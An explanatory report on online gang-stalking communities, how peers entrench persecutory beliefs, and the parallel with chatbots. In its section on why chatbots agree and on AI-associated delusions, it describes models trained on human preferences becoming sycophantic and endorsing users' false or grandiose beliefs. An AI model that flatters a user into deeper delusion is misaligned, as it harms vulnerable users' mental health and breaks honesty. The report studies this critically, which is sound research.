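# Lessons from online communities that entrench persecutory beliefs for conversational AI

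## Persecutory beliefs, the communities built on them, and chatbots that agree

A persecutory delusion is a person's fixed belief that others intend to harm them, held despite strong evidence against it. Until recently, someone with such a belief usually lived among relatives, neighbours and doctors who did not share it. Around the turn of the millennium, people who believed that large numbers of strangers were following and harassing them started to find one another on the web. They call the campaign gang-stalking and themselves targeted individuals. This report uses the term gang-stalking for the belief, without implying that the campaign exists. In the 2020s, people with such beliefs could also turn to chatbots, programs that answer in fluent text at any hour and tend to agree with their users because of how companies train them. In both places, people can find confirmation of a frightening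 belief instead of doubt. How similar the two are depends on what these beliefs are, who holds them and why chatbots agree.

### What makes a belief a delusion

Persecutory delusions are the most common kind of delusion, and they are on a continuum with milder and far more widespread suspicion, according to the review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026). The boundary between the two depends on the definition of delusion, which psychiatrists and philosophers dispute.

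*Delusions in the DSM 5* (Bortolotti, 2013) quotes the definition of a delusion from the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM. That edition defined a delusion as a false belief, based on a wrong inference about the outside world, that a person keeps despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. It excluded beliefs that the person's "culture or subculture" ordinarily accepts. The fifth edition's shorter main description is "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". According to the same passage, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces, clinicians sometimes struggle to tell a delusion from a strongly held idea.

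Falsity is a poor test of whether a belief is a delusion, because a badly founded belief can still be true. This matters for beliefs about being stalked, since stalking is common. The other traditional criteria are little better. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, note that certainty, resistance to correction and impossible content can each be absent from what clinicians would still call a delusion, and that all three also occur in religious experience, superstition and conspiracy thinking. Bortolotti, Gunn and Sullivan-Bissett, in *What Makes a Belief Delusional?*, attribute the problem to a lack of agreement about what causes delusions, which forces definitions to rely on surface features such as poor support from evidence or damage to a person's life.

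The exemption for subcultures is the part that online communities challenge most. In *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet*, Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006) collected ten self-published web accounts of mind control, and ten each of cancer, depression and being stalked. Three psychiatrists who did not know the study's purpose read the plain text, and all agreed that the mind-control accounts expressed delusional beliefs. The researchers then mapped the hyperlinks leading out from those ten sites. Any two points in the network were an average of 1.6 steps apart, against 4.5 in a random network of the same size, and the links converged on a few hubs. The network was far from random, though less tightly knit than the established social networks used for comparison (a clustering score of 0.16, against 0.59 to 0.75).

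The people who wrote these pages therefore had something like a subculture, formed around the belief in question. Read literally, the DSM wording would stop a clinician from calling that belief a delusion. Bell and colleagues noted the absurd result that a patient could be "cured" by the nearest computer with an internet connection. The problem has outlasted the DSM's fourth edition. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the World Health Organization's ICD-11 still requires that a delusion not be culturally normative. One could argue that the exemption fits beliefs people absorb from a culture, and not beliefs they already held when they built a culture around them, but that argument works only if someone can establish which came first.

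### What targeted individuals describe

The harassment that targeted individuals describe consists largely of things that happen to everyone. In *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)*, Lustig and colleagues (2021) give examples such as people clearing their throats, muttering or giving dirty looks in passing, or a car starting up as the person drives by. Each act is harmless on its own, but the targeted individual perceives them all as deliberate and connected, the work of a network that may run to thousands of people. The distress comes from their accumulation over months or years. In *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, Sheridan, James and Roth (2020) found reports of being followed or watched in 47 of the 50 web accounts they analysed.

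These reports differ from ordinary complaints of stalking in two further ways. There is no identifiable culprit, whereas a typical stalker is one person who may occasionally involve others, usually without their knowledge. There is also seldom a clear motive, and many of the people making the reports conclude that the aim is to make them look mentally ill so that nobody will believe them.

People who hold a persecutory belief of this kind can always find something that seems to confirm it, since any busy street has coughs, glances and parked cars. They also find it very hard to prove the belief to anyone else, which adds to their misery.

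### How many people report it

The main survey is Sheridan and James's *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)* (2015). They put an anonymous questionnaire online for people who considered themselves victims of stalking, and 1,040 respondents met research definitions of stalking. Of these, 128 (12.3%) reported stalking by a group. The researchers compared them with 128 randomly chosen respondents who reported a single stalker. They judged all 128 group cases likely to be delusional, against five (3.9%) of the individual cases. Respondents who reported group stalking also scored higher on depressive and post-traumatic symptoms, and their work and social lives had suffered more.

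The contrast is stark, but the sample limits what it can support. Respondents were self-selected, so the share among all stalking victims could be well above or below 12.3%. They were also anonymous, so nobody could interview them or check police files, and raters judged accounts "likely to be delusional" from written answers alone. If a rater thinks a coordinated campaign by strangers is almost impossible, they will classify every account of one as delusional, and the 100% figure will partly reflect that view. The view is reasonable for most such accounts, but it is a weaker basis for telling a particular person that nobody is following them, especially since real stalkers sometimes enlist friends or relatives.

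Sheridan, James and Roth later used the survey share to estimate lifetime prevalence among Western adults at 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men. They start from conservative findings that 8% of women and 2% of men are stalked at some point, and say that about 12% of stalking reports involve a group. Those inputs should give 0.96% and 0.24%. The paper doesn't show its working, but they may have divided 8 and 2 by 12, which gives 0.667 and 0.167, instead of taking 12% of each.

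The corrected estimate is still uncertain. A US Department of Justice study that the same paper cites found that 6.8% of stalking victims reported three or more stalkers with no single person responsible. Using that share would lower the estimate for women to 0.54%. Other surveys have found stalking to be twice as common as the conservative figure, which would raise the estimate for women to 1.9%. The calculation also applies one share to both sexes. All of these figures count people who report group stalking, some of whom may really be stalked by a group. The evidence supports an estimate of around one woman in a hundred, and fewer men, but not much more precision than that.

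### From personal pages to large forums

Beliefs about hidden machinery and unseen persecutors are much older than the web. In 1810 a London apothecary published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang controlled him with a pneumatic device called the air loom. The web made it easier for people with such beliefs to find each other. *Can Social Media Solve the Puzzle of Paranoia?* (2023) quotes the writer Beauman as saying that anyone who came to hold such a belief before the internet "would have been isolated".

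The earliest communities researchers studied consisted of personal web pages. The pages Bell and colleagues sampled before early 2004 blamed different perpetrators, such as ex-military neighbours, the Canadian police and the Dutch government, but cited the same few sources. These included the CIA's MKULTRA programme, which really did test drugs on unwitting people, and a scientific paper on hearing pulsed electromagnetic energy. Bell and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that the pages' writers were exchanging information. But similar accounts need not mean copying. *Haunted people syndrome revisited* (Lange, Houran and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the 2015 survey and found that the pattern of group-stalking experiences resembled the pattern of experiences among people who report ghosts, with no clear statistical sign of contagion.

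Forums and social platforms followed, and then video. *Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube* (Lustig et al., 2021) describes how members film strangers walking or driving past, post the footage as proof, and call the supposed harassers "perps". *Gangstalking and Targeted Individuals* (Zoschak and Reyes, 2024), an overview for the extremism research group ISD, reports that by August 2024 there were a Reddit forum with over 60,000 members, a website with nearly 50,000 visits a month, dozens of self-published books, and thousands of videos on YouTube and TikTok. Membership only roughly indicates how many people hold the beliefs, because some people run several accounts and others post to disagree, usually gently. A few of those who disagree once considered themselves targeted. Zoschak and Reyes also link several shootings in the United States to people who held such beliefs,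 but stress that the vast majority never act or speak violently.

Other contested beliefs and conditions besides gang-stalking have communities of this kind. People who believe that fibres are emerging from their skin, a condition they call Morgellons disease, have organised online since the early 2000s. Bell and colleagues mention websites promoting anorexia as an early parallel.

### Why a chatbot agrees

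A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the context, meaning the earlier messages the model reads when it writes a reply. The model has learned a great deal about the world from its training text, but no step in this process observes the parked car.

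Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are coughing in code. A chatbot might reply with a sympathetic question, tactful doubt or confirmation. How likely each reply is depends heavily on a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring rule, called the reward, to these choices, then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If agreement scores well, the model becomes sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

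Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief in 30% of its replies, and every endorsing reply scores one point above every correcting reply. The endorsement rate rises to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2. If the model originally endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to just under 3% at β = 1, because there is little to amplify. Under light optimisation, agreement with false beliefs grows if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough to increase it.

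Newer data give only mixed support to the usual account, repeated by Au Yeung and colleagues, that human raters favour answers matching their own beliefs whether or not the answers are accurate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable replies were in three large datasets of human comparisons. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties were the most common result. The gap was often widest where the user was right. But on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, it reached 23.4 points in a dataset built from ordinary users' votes and was slightly negative in one whose designers had recruited annotators across five countries to capture diverse values.

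These results weaken the idea that people simply reward flattery. Raters' preferences could still make models flatter users, since optimisation can amplify a small preference for flattery, and that preference is evidently large in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of agreement unrelated to raters. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models.

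### AI-associated delusions

Clinicians and journalists have described people whose delusions began or worsened during heavy chatbot use. "AI-associated delusions" is the more careful name for these cases because it indicates the timing without implying that the chatbot was the cause. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) use the term more narrowly, for persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot build up together over sustained interaction. They think this shared construction separates the cases from older delusions about radios or satellites, but they leave open whether the mechanism is new or an old one intensified.

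Many specialists dislike the popular name "AI psychosis". Besides delusions, psychosis usually covers hallucinations and disordered thinking, which these reports seldom mention. In *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All* (Hart, 2025), James MacCabe of King's College London called the name a misnomer and suggested "AI delusional disorder". The psychiatrist John Torous said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that what clinicians see looks very different from what the press describes. He and his co-authors treat the phrase as a media label for several distinct things. Nielsen and Osler add that it lumps together disorders that need different treatment.

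Au Yeung and colleagues, however, argue that a recognised name would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use, give researchers common criteria and put pressure on developers. They weigh these benefits against stigma and the risk of defining a syndrome from anecdotes. Some clinical researchers already use the term for patients in hospital records, as in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026). The practical benefits are real, but most would come from any agreed name, including one that makes no causal claim.

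Reported cases of delusions linked to chatbot use more often involve grandiose beliefs than persecutory ones, so most do not look much like gang-stalking. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts that users and their relatives had sent to a support group. Clinicians coded delusions in 102 accounts, of which 58 (56.9%) involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission or discovery, and 35 (34.3%) involved persecutory ones. Persecutory delusions were more common than grandiose ones in an ordinary psychiatric sample. In *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025) studied 201 patients with delusions at a Los Angeles day programme and recorded persecutory delusions in 47.8% and grandiose ones in 18.9%.

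Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference. That would fit with *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore and colleagues, 2026), which found that chatbots' encouragement of users' grandeur is a hallmark of such conversations. Selection could explain it too. The accounts came from people who had already decided that a chatbot had done harm, and someone who still believes in the persecution has little reason to blame the chatbot that agreed with them. Someone who thinks their phone is hacked may also never use a chatbot. The targeted-individual communities are a closer precedent for the 35 persecutory reports than for the others.

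## How members of these communities confirm one another's beliefs

Peer validation is the confirmation of a belief or experience by other people who say they share it. Targeted individuals usually start looking for it after they tell relatives, the police or a doctor what is happening to them and nobody believes them.

### From disbelief to reliance

A 2008 New York Times article, quoted in Neuroanthropology's *Demons on the Web* (2008), described people who had reported stalkers and mind-controlling technology to police, doctors or family, and who said that others often called them crazy. The article also reported that doctors had medicated some of them or put them in locked wards, and that some had lost their jobs. Seven of the ten people whose mind-control pages Bell and colleagues studied mentioned contact with psychiatric services, so most had probably heard a psychiatric explanation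 and rejected it.

Being disbelieved does not ease the fear, and it is lonely. Sheridan, James and Roth found that 34% of the 50 web accounts they analysed described isolation and loneliness (cited in Johnston's 2023 review of the field, *Can Social Media Research Solve the Puzzle of Paranoia?*).

The person then searches for the experience online. In 2016, a search for "gang-stalking" brought up many pages that treated it as fact, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Boing Boing (2016). Lorraine Sheridan told the newspaper that no sites argued the other side, whereas people who searched for anorexia or suicide would also find medical information. That is less true now, as Johnston found debunking articles and neutral reports as well as first-person accounts. Even so, someone who searches for what has been happening to them will probably find people describing the same thing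 before they find a psychiatrist's article.

People who search online for others with the same experiences first find relief. One man told the New York Times that he had suspected there were others like him but had not been sure until he found the community. *Ruins of people's lives* (Beauman, 2013) cites a blogger who assures readers that victims' stories are consistent all over the world. Much of that consistency comes from the search itself, which finds people who reached the same conclusion and misses everyone who heard the same coughs and thought nothing of them. Readers can easily mistake it for independent corroboration.

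A search can also make the fear worse. Johnston illustrates this with a plausible path through the links, without having tracked any real reader. A page about energy weapons leads to one about technology that supposedly beams voices into the skull, and then to one about "street theater", scenes that passers-by supposedly act out for the target. Someone who arrived suspicious of a neighbour could leave with several new fears.

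Posts on the largest gang-stalking forum readily drew replies. *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* draws on 420 threads from about seven weeks in 2020, with an average of 6.5 posts each. An opening post was therefore followed by five or six more on average, some perhaps by the same person. Most contributors believed gang-stalking was real. They offered similar experiences, encouragement and advice, and a newcomer could talk without the stigma of a psychiatric label.

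Members don't believe every account, however. Some told others that they needed help with their mental health, and people who were sure they were being gang-stalked dismissed certain accounts as too bizarre. Members judge a newcomer's account by whether it fits what they find credible, so an accepted account may seem to have been tested even though none of them can check whether the events happened.

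Some people may gain a sense of importance as well as company. Johnston reports that O'Keeffe and colleagues, in a 2019 analysis of one man's book about his persecution, concluded that being targeted had confirmed his feeling that he had always been special. Johnston suggests that negative attention may be better than none. One memoir is weak evidence for this, and in Sheridan and James's survey, respondents who reported group stalking had more symptoms of depression and trauma than other stalking victims.

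In the last step, the person comes to rely on those who believe them. Experienced members write guides for newcomers, and Boing Boing reproduces advice warning that doubting relatives "could be in on it" and telling readers not to visit a psychiatrist. Tulane University's *Internet diagnoses interfere with treatment, says forensic psychiatrist* covers a lecture in which the psychiatrist James Brad McConville described the same pattern. People who follow this advice lose touch with those most likely to suggest another explanation. They may also come to depend on the community for most of their company, and would then lose their friends if they gave up the belief.

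Peers may add to a persecutory belief, but they are evidently not necessary to sustain it. The 2008 New York Times article opens with people who lived with their terror alone for years before they found anyone who agreed. Their experience counts against the view of a psychiatrist in the same article, who compared such beliefs to a shark that needs constant feeding and thought they would fade without repeated reinforcement.

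### Measuring a community by its links

Bell and colleagues published their study of web pages reporting mind control in 2006, before the large forums existed. They found the pages through search engines and by following links. They excluded the site that held most of the mind-control reports because its editor might have shaped them, and used only pages that a single person had published independently.

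The three psychiatrists read these accounts and the 30 about cancer, depression and stalking as untitled printouts in the same font and layout. They rated each for delusions, hallucinations and passivity symptoms (the sense that an outside force controls one's thoughts or body). The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for delusions, 0.90 for passivity and 0.68 for hallucinations. For the ten mind-control accounts alone, kappa for delusions was 1. When asked to guess a diagnosis for these ten, the psychiatrists chose schizophrenia in 29 of 30 ratings and delusional disorder in the other.

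The psychiatrists did not know the study's purpose, but they could easily tell a page about chemotherapy from one about a police brain implant. Their agreement shows that trained readers recognise this kind of text, but none of them interviewed the writers. The accounts of stalking are a better comparison because those writers also described persecution. The mind-control accounts still showed significantly more signs of psychosis than the stalking accounts.

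In the second half of the study, Bell and colleagues examined whether the writers formed a community. They treated each website as a point and each hyperlink as a line, and calculated three measures. Mean distance is the average number of steps on the shortest route from one site to another. Clustering is the chance that two sites connected to the same third site are also connected to each other, much as two friends of one person often know each other. Centralisation is how much links concentrate on a few sites. It is 100% when every link runs to or from a single hub, and 0% when all sites have the same number of links. They compared the results with a random network that had the same number of sites and links, and with three real social networks from earlier studies.

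| Measure | Mind-control sites | Random network of the same size | Early computer conferencing | Amateur radio | University karate club |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean distance | 1.571 | 4.527 | 1.345 | 2.034 | 2.408 |
| Clustering | 0.158 | 0.010 | 0.750 | 0.687 | 0.588 |
| Centralisation | 49.25% | 1.29% | 49.26% | 48.84% | 39.96% |

The short average distance between sites probably results from how Bell and colleagues collected links, so it is doubtful evidence for their view that information travels efficiently through the group. They collected links only from the ten accounts, so every route a reader can follow by clicking forwards starts at one of those ten and is almost certain to be short. The average of 1.571 must cover only pairs of sites connected by such routes. If routes could run along links in either direction, that average would require direct links between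 at least 43% of all pairs of sites. Direct links must have been much rarer than that, because the random network had just as many links and an average of 4.5.

The hub has a similar explanation. It was probably one of the ten writers, who had a long page of links, because any site outside the ten could have at most ten links in the data, one from each account.

Clustering is the best evidence of the three. The researchers collected links from only ten sites, so any triangle of linked sites must include at least two of the ten that link to each other. The clustering score was 16 times that of the random network, which means that some of these writers knew of one another and sent readers to one another's pages. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers did not collect links between the other sites.

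The study examined hyperlinks rather than conversations, so it could not show whether the writers comforted or persuaded each other. Bell and colleagues added that the writers probably also belonged to a wider community of people without psychosis who had similar concerns for other reasons. They left open whether this kind of support network "works well for all, if any, individuals".

### The subculture exemption

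The study's best-known conclusion is that the DSM's exemption for beliefs shared by a subculture, read literally, means a delusional belief stops counting as a delusion once believers form a community around it. That argument no longer depends on the study's ten linked websites, since *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* reports that the largest gang-stalking forum had 13,598 members in 2020.

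Later manuals have only partly dealt with the problem. The DSM's fifth edition dropped the general exemption from its main description but kept culture as a test for bizarre delusions, which must be "not understandable to same-culture peers" (quoted in *I was trying to save the world*). The manual's glossary still contains the older definition, including the subculture clause, and *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* cites it as the fifth edition's definition. The ICD-11's version of the clause, reproduced in CISMeF's *Delusion*, gives an article of religious faith as its example of an exempt belief.

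Another response has been to put shared beliefs in a different category. An older European tradition separates delusions, which are unique to the individual and usually start suddenly, from overvalued ideas, which a person shares with others and which fit their personality and grow over time. Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, argue that this distinction worked reasonably well until online communities blurred it. They also point out that the DSM's fifth edition defines overvalued ideas as beliefs that a person's subculture does *not* accept. Under that definition and the glossary's definition of a delusion, a belief shared by an online community is neither an overvalued idea nor a delusion.

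Some forensic psychiatrists now use the term "extreme overvalued belief", mostly in cases of violent extremism, for rigid, emotionally charged beliefs that people share. The category suits someone who absorbed an ideology from a group, but it suits gang-stalking less well because many targeted individuals describe years of fear before they found a group. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* suggests that the simplest way to recognise a delusion is to look for other evidence of a psychotic disorder. This would probably be enough to identify delusions in Bell's ten writers, who described outside control of their minds or bodies, but it would not help with a person whose only symptom is the belief.

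The argument that the exemption should cover only beliefs people absorb from a culture has some support in philosophy. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* quotes Dominic Murphy, who says that people normally pick up beliefs from those around them, including ones that outsiders find weird. On that view, it doesn't matter how many people now agree with someone.

Exactly what the subculture accepts also matters. A congregation may accept that God speaks to people and still worry about a member who says God has told him to stop eating. Similarly, a forum's members may agree that gang-stalking exists, but they cannot know whether a particular neighbour's cough was part of it. If the exemption covered only the general belief, a clinician could still ask whether a person's own conclusions are delusional.

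Some clinicians set aside the definition of a delusion. Burns, who led the Los Angeles study of 201 patients with delusions, says in ScienceBlog's *It’s getting harder to distinguish between reality and delusion thanks to technology* that she now focuses more on the distress or impairment a belief causes than on whether it is true. This lets treatment start without an argument about subcultures. Clinicians still need to ask whether the belief is true, because people with real stalkers are also distressed and impaired, and they need protection.

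### Relief that fixes a cause

Bell and colleagues did not say whether the support helped people. Dietrich (2015), in *Gang stalking*, a master's thesis in social work at Smith College, argued that it eventually harms them. In Dietrich's account, people arrive with a vague anxiety about being watched, and the community soothes it by giving it a definite cause, which makes the delusion concrete. Relatives and professionals then find it virtually impossible to help, and the person becomes more isolated.

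Dietrich explains how such groups form with emergent norm theory, which holds that people in a confusing situation without settled rules work out together what is going on and how to behave. She explains why people are drawn to them with relational theory, which treats the need for connection as central to psychological life. Together, the theories account for the real need that the websites meet, which an explanation based only on misinformation leaves out. A relative who offers only a correction therefore offers less than the community does.

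The thesis is theoretical, though, and Dietrich did not follow people before and after they joined. Relief at being given a definite cause is not harmful in itself. A person with unexplained pain may feel better on hearing a correct diagnosis, before any treatment works. If Dietrich is right, this particular cause does harm because it leads people to suspect their relatives and doctors. The argument is therefore strongest against advice to distrust them and weaker against the companionship the communities offer. It also assumes that people arrive with a vague fear, so it does not apply to those who were already certain.

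### Support that leaves the explanation open

Ken Duckworth, then medical director of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, said in 2008 that some people might find such websites healing. In *Online psychosis*, a post on Mind Hacks, Bell called this perhaps the most sensible comment in the New York Times article. The best evidence that peer support can help people with unusual experiences comes instead from groups for people who hear voices.

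The first of these groups started in the Netherlands in 1987, and they have since spread to many countries. Members meet to talk about the voices they hear and decide together how to run the group. They may explain the voices as illness, trauma, spirits or anything else, and nobody tells them they are wrong. The groups aim to confirm the experience without settling its cause.

Schaefer, Boumans and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 members of seven Dutch groups for *Emerging Processes Within Peer-Support Hearing Voices Groups*. The benefits members valued at first closely resembled those that targeted individuals find online. The members learned that they were not the only ones, nobody laughed at them, and they could say things they had never told anyone. They also exchanged practical advice, and some made friends.

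Over time, some groups moved on to what Schaefer and colleagues call mutual self-reflection, in which members ask each other open questions and compare explanations. One member, after hearing others attribute their voices to a satellite, the television or God, went home determined not to be fooled any more and began to ignore the voices, which stopped within days. This is one person's recollection and little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a group that endorses no single explanation can lead someone to question their own.

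The groups did not suit everybody. Some members felt overwhelmed by explanations they had never considered, and some who saw their voices as a disease struggled with a philosophy that treats hearing voices as normal human variation. One complained that other members' stories were delusional and that those members should deal with that first. Schaefer and colleagues did not interview anyone who left after one or two meetings, so the results probably favour the groups.

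Studies in Britain have similar findings and similar weaknesses. In an online group run by the National Health Service, 85% of participants found it useful to meet other people who hear voices, 58% said the group had made their voices less distressing, and 58% found the group itself distressing at times, according to *Online Hearing Voices Peer Support Groups*. These percentages may represent only a few people. For *‘It was like a little family’*, Branitsky, Bowe and colleagues (2026) interviewed all nine participants in a feasibility trial of an online group in the same health service.

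An earlier survey, reported in *Assessing the Impact and Effectiveness of Hearing Voices Network Self-Help Groups*, reached more people but had no comparison group. Researchers sent it to 62 groups across England and received 101 responses, fewer than two per group. They compared the answers with the neutral midpoint of each scale, which shows whether members liked their group but not how they would have done without it.

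This evidence suggests that people can get relief and company from peers who do not endorse their explanation, but it is less clear that the approach would work for gang-stalking. A person can say "I hear a voice" without saying where it comes from, but "they are following me" already includes an explanation. A group would have to confirm something narrower, such as the fear, the lost sleep or the fact that a stranger coughed. The Dutch groups also ran alongside treatment. Of the members who answered questions about their care, 86% had recently taken antipsychotic medication and over 90% had seen a mental health professional in the previous six months. Newcomers to gang-stalking communities, by contrast, may find advice to avoid psychiatrists.

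Targeted individuals disagree about who is behind the persecution. Boing Boing's excerpt mentions the financial elite, aliens, neighbours and Freemasons as rival suspects. A newcomer can hear many theories about who is responsible, but far fewer about why an ordinary cough might seem to be aimed at them.

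## How a shared vocabulary makes the persecution sound established

Members who disagree about who is behind the persecution still call it "gangstalking". The term joins two familiar words, one of which, "stalking", is the name of a real crime. Someone hearing it for the first time could easily take it for an offence that police keep statistics on. The psychiatrist Andrew Lustig and the linguists Gavin Brookes and Daniel Hunt studied the term and the vocabulary around it in *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)*.

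### Which words set the forum apart

The researchers tried to collect 500 threads from the largest gang-stalking forum, but users had deleted 80 of their own threads. The remaining 420 contained 2,749 posts and about 225,800 words. If people tend to delete threads they have come to doubt, the remaining threads make the forum's members look more certain than they were.

The researchers used keyword analysis to find the forum's characteristic words. They compared how often each word occurs on the forum and in 11 million words of British conversation, sampled between 2012 and 2016. Simple counts would not work, because words like "the" and "and" top almost any list. "Gangstalking" occurs 380 times on the forum, or about 1,680 times per million words, and never in the conversations.

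To count as a keyword, a word had to pass a significance test, which made it very unlikely that the difference in frequency arose by chance, and reach a minimum log ratio. The log ratio measures the size of the difference and is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. CASS's *Log Ratio*, a guide by the measure's inventor, explains that each extra point doubles the ratio, so a word that is twice as frequent scores 1 and a word that is four times as frequent scores 2. The researchers' cutoff of 1.5 means 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as frequent. Their paper gives the figure as 2.25, which is 1.5 squared and appears to be a mistake.

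"Evidence", for example, occurs 128 times on the forum, or 567 times per million words. It could be a keyword only if people used it in conversation no more than about 200 times per million words. "Gangstalking" never occurs in the 11 million words of conversation, so its ratio can't be calculated. If it had occurred once, the forum's rate would still be about 18,500 times higher, a log ratio of about 14.

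Which words count as keywords depends heavily on the reference texts. *How Key Words are calculated*, a guide to the software the researchers used, gives the example of a text on the anatomy of spiders. Words like "leg" and "eight" would stand out unless the reference texts were also about spiders. The gang-stalking forum's keywords include "https", "lol" and "post", which would probably stand out in any forum compared with speech. "Help" and "anyone" might be keywords in any support group. A forum for people with a single known stalker would have been a better comparison for finding the words specific to this belief.

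### Wording that takes the campaign for granted

The researchers used statistics only to pick out words worth examining. They then read those words in context and described several ways members' wording makes the campaign sound like a fact.

One way to make the persecution sound established is to turn an action into a noun, which linguists call nominalization. "I think people are following me" mentions a person who thinks something and people who may or may not be following. "The gangstalking got worse" leaves out both and describes a thing that can grow by itself. This is convenient when nobody can identify a culprit. The word "the" also implies that it is a particular thing the reader should recognise. "The" came directly before "gangstalking" 47 times, about one in eight uses of the word. Some of those phrases use "gangstalking" to describe another noun, as "the gangstalking network" would,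 so "the gangstalking" on its own is rarer.

Other phrases presuppose the campaign, meaning they take it for granted without stating it. A good way to find a presupposition is to negate the sentence and see what is still assumed. "Their gangstalking games scare me" and "their gangstalking games don't scare me" differ on whether the speaker is afraid, but both presuppose the games. A reader who wants to dispute the games has to interrupt the conversation to challenge something nobody stated. Most people accept it instead, at least for the sake of the conversation, which linguists call accommodation.

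Experiments give mixed evidence on whether such phrases change what people believe. In Loftus (1975), 100 students watched a short film of a car accident, after which half answered questions like "Did you see a broken headlight?" and half answered questions like "Did you see the broken headlight?" The students who read "the" were more likely to report objects that had not been in the film. *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them* (Thoma, Becker and Kißler, 2023) reports that effect for advertisements and political statements. But when Achimova (2025) compared four kinds of presupposing phrase with plain assertions, none was clearly more credible, and phrases with words like "again" were less credible. People who knew about the topic were less likely to accept false information in either form. Newcomers to the forum seldom know more about the supposed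 network than members tell them, so it is harder for them to object. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions* (2025) reports that chatbots can have trouble objecting too.

Members also label the people involved as "perps" (113 uses), short for perpetrators, or "TI" (144 uses), short for targeted individual. Someone who writes that two perps got on the bus is assuming the passengers are guilty before they have done anything. "TI" likewise implies that somebody is doing the targeting.

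Abbreviations make supposed technology sound like standard equipment. "V2K" stands for "voice to skull", a device that members believe can send sounds into a person's mind. "The V2K kept me awake" sounds more technical than "I heard voices all night", but the full name does little more than describe hearing a voice in one's head.

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) found that jargon made circular explanations like this one more satisfying, because readers assumed that the technical terms filled the gaps. Even invented terms had this effect across the nine experiments, which had 6,698 participants. Jargon did not improve explanations that were already complete, and its effect on circular ones shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write an explanation themselves.

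However, V2K was a minor topic on the forum. Lustig and colleagues counted 69 references to it, so it appeared in at most one post in 40. It is not on their list of keywords, probably because a keyword had to appear in at least 69 different posts and some people used the term more than once.

"Seems" is more surprising, because it normally expresses doubt. Members used "seem", "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly" 220 times in all. Someone might write "they seem to know when I leave the house", which is tentative about what "they" know but takes for granted that "they" exist. The researchers found that members used these words to speculate about the details of their experiences and never to question the campaign itself. A writer who hedges the details can also sound careful, which may make the rest of the account more believable.

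Forum members still argued about whether the campaign existed, using words outside the shared vocabulary. Apart from grammatical words, the five words most strongly associated with "gangstalking" included "believe", "think" and "real". How members dealt with doubters matters as much as the vocabulary.

### What a common name does

A shared name groups experiences that have little else in common. One person hears coughing, another sees the same car twice, and a third hears voices at night. If all three call their experiences gangstalking, they seem to have the same problem, and they can compare notes and comfort each other. Lustig and colleagues suggest that the name may also give people some sense of order and control over experiences they can't otherwise understand.

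A label can also make one cause seem likely. In *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017), 160 American adults read about a person's odd behaviour. In one story, a man took a painting from his office after a colleague told him to as a joke. Some participants read that he had a tendency to imitate people and obey commands, while others read the same description with a name for the tendency, "Depathapy".

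The researchers had invented the name, and it added no information, but it raised the average satisfaction rating of such explanations from 3.40 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Participants who saw the name were also more likely to think that everyone with the tendency shared a single cause. In a later experiment, explanations with and without the name both said outright that the condition caused the behaviour, and the gap in satisfaction fell to 0.34 points. This suggests that the name had worked largely by hinting at a cause.

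Hemmatian (2020) found that a label in common use leads people to believe the symptoms it covers share a cause, even if the category is a random collection of symptoms. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, found that Democrats and Republicans were more persuaded by circular explanations when the label was well established in their own party. The label "gangstalking" is very well established on the forum.

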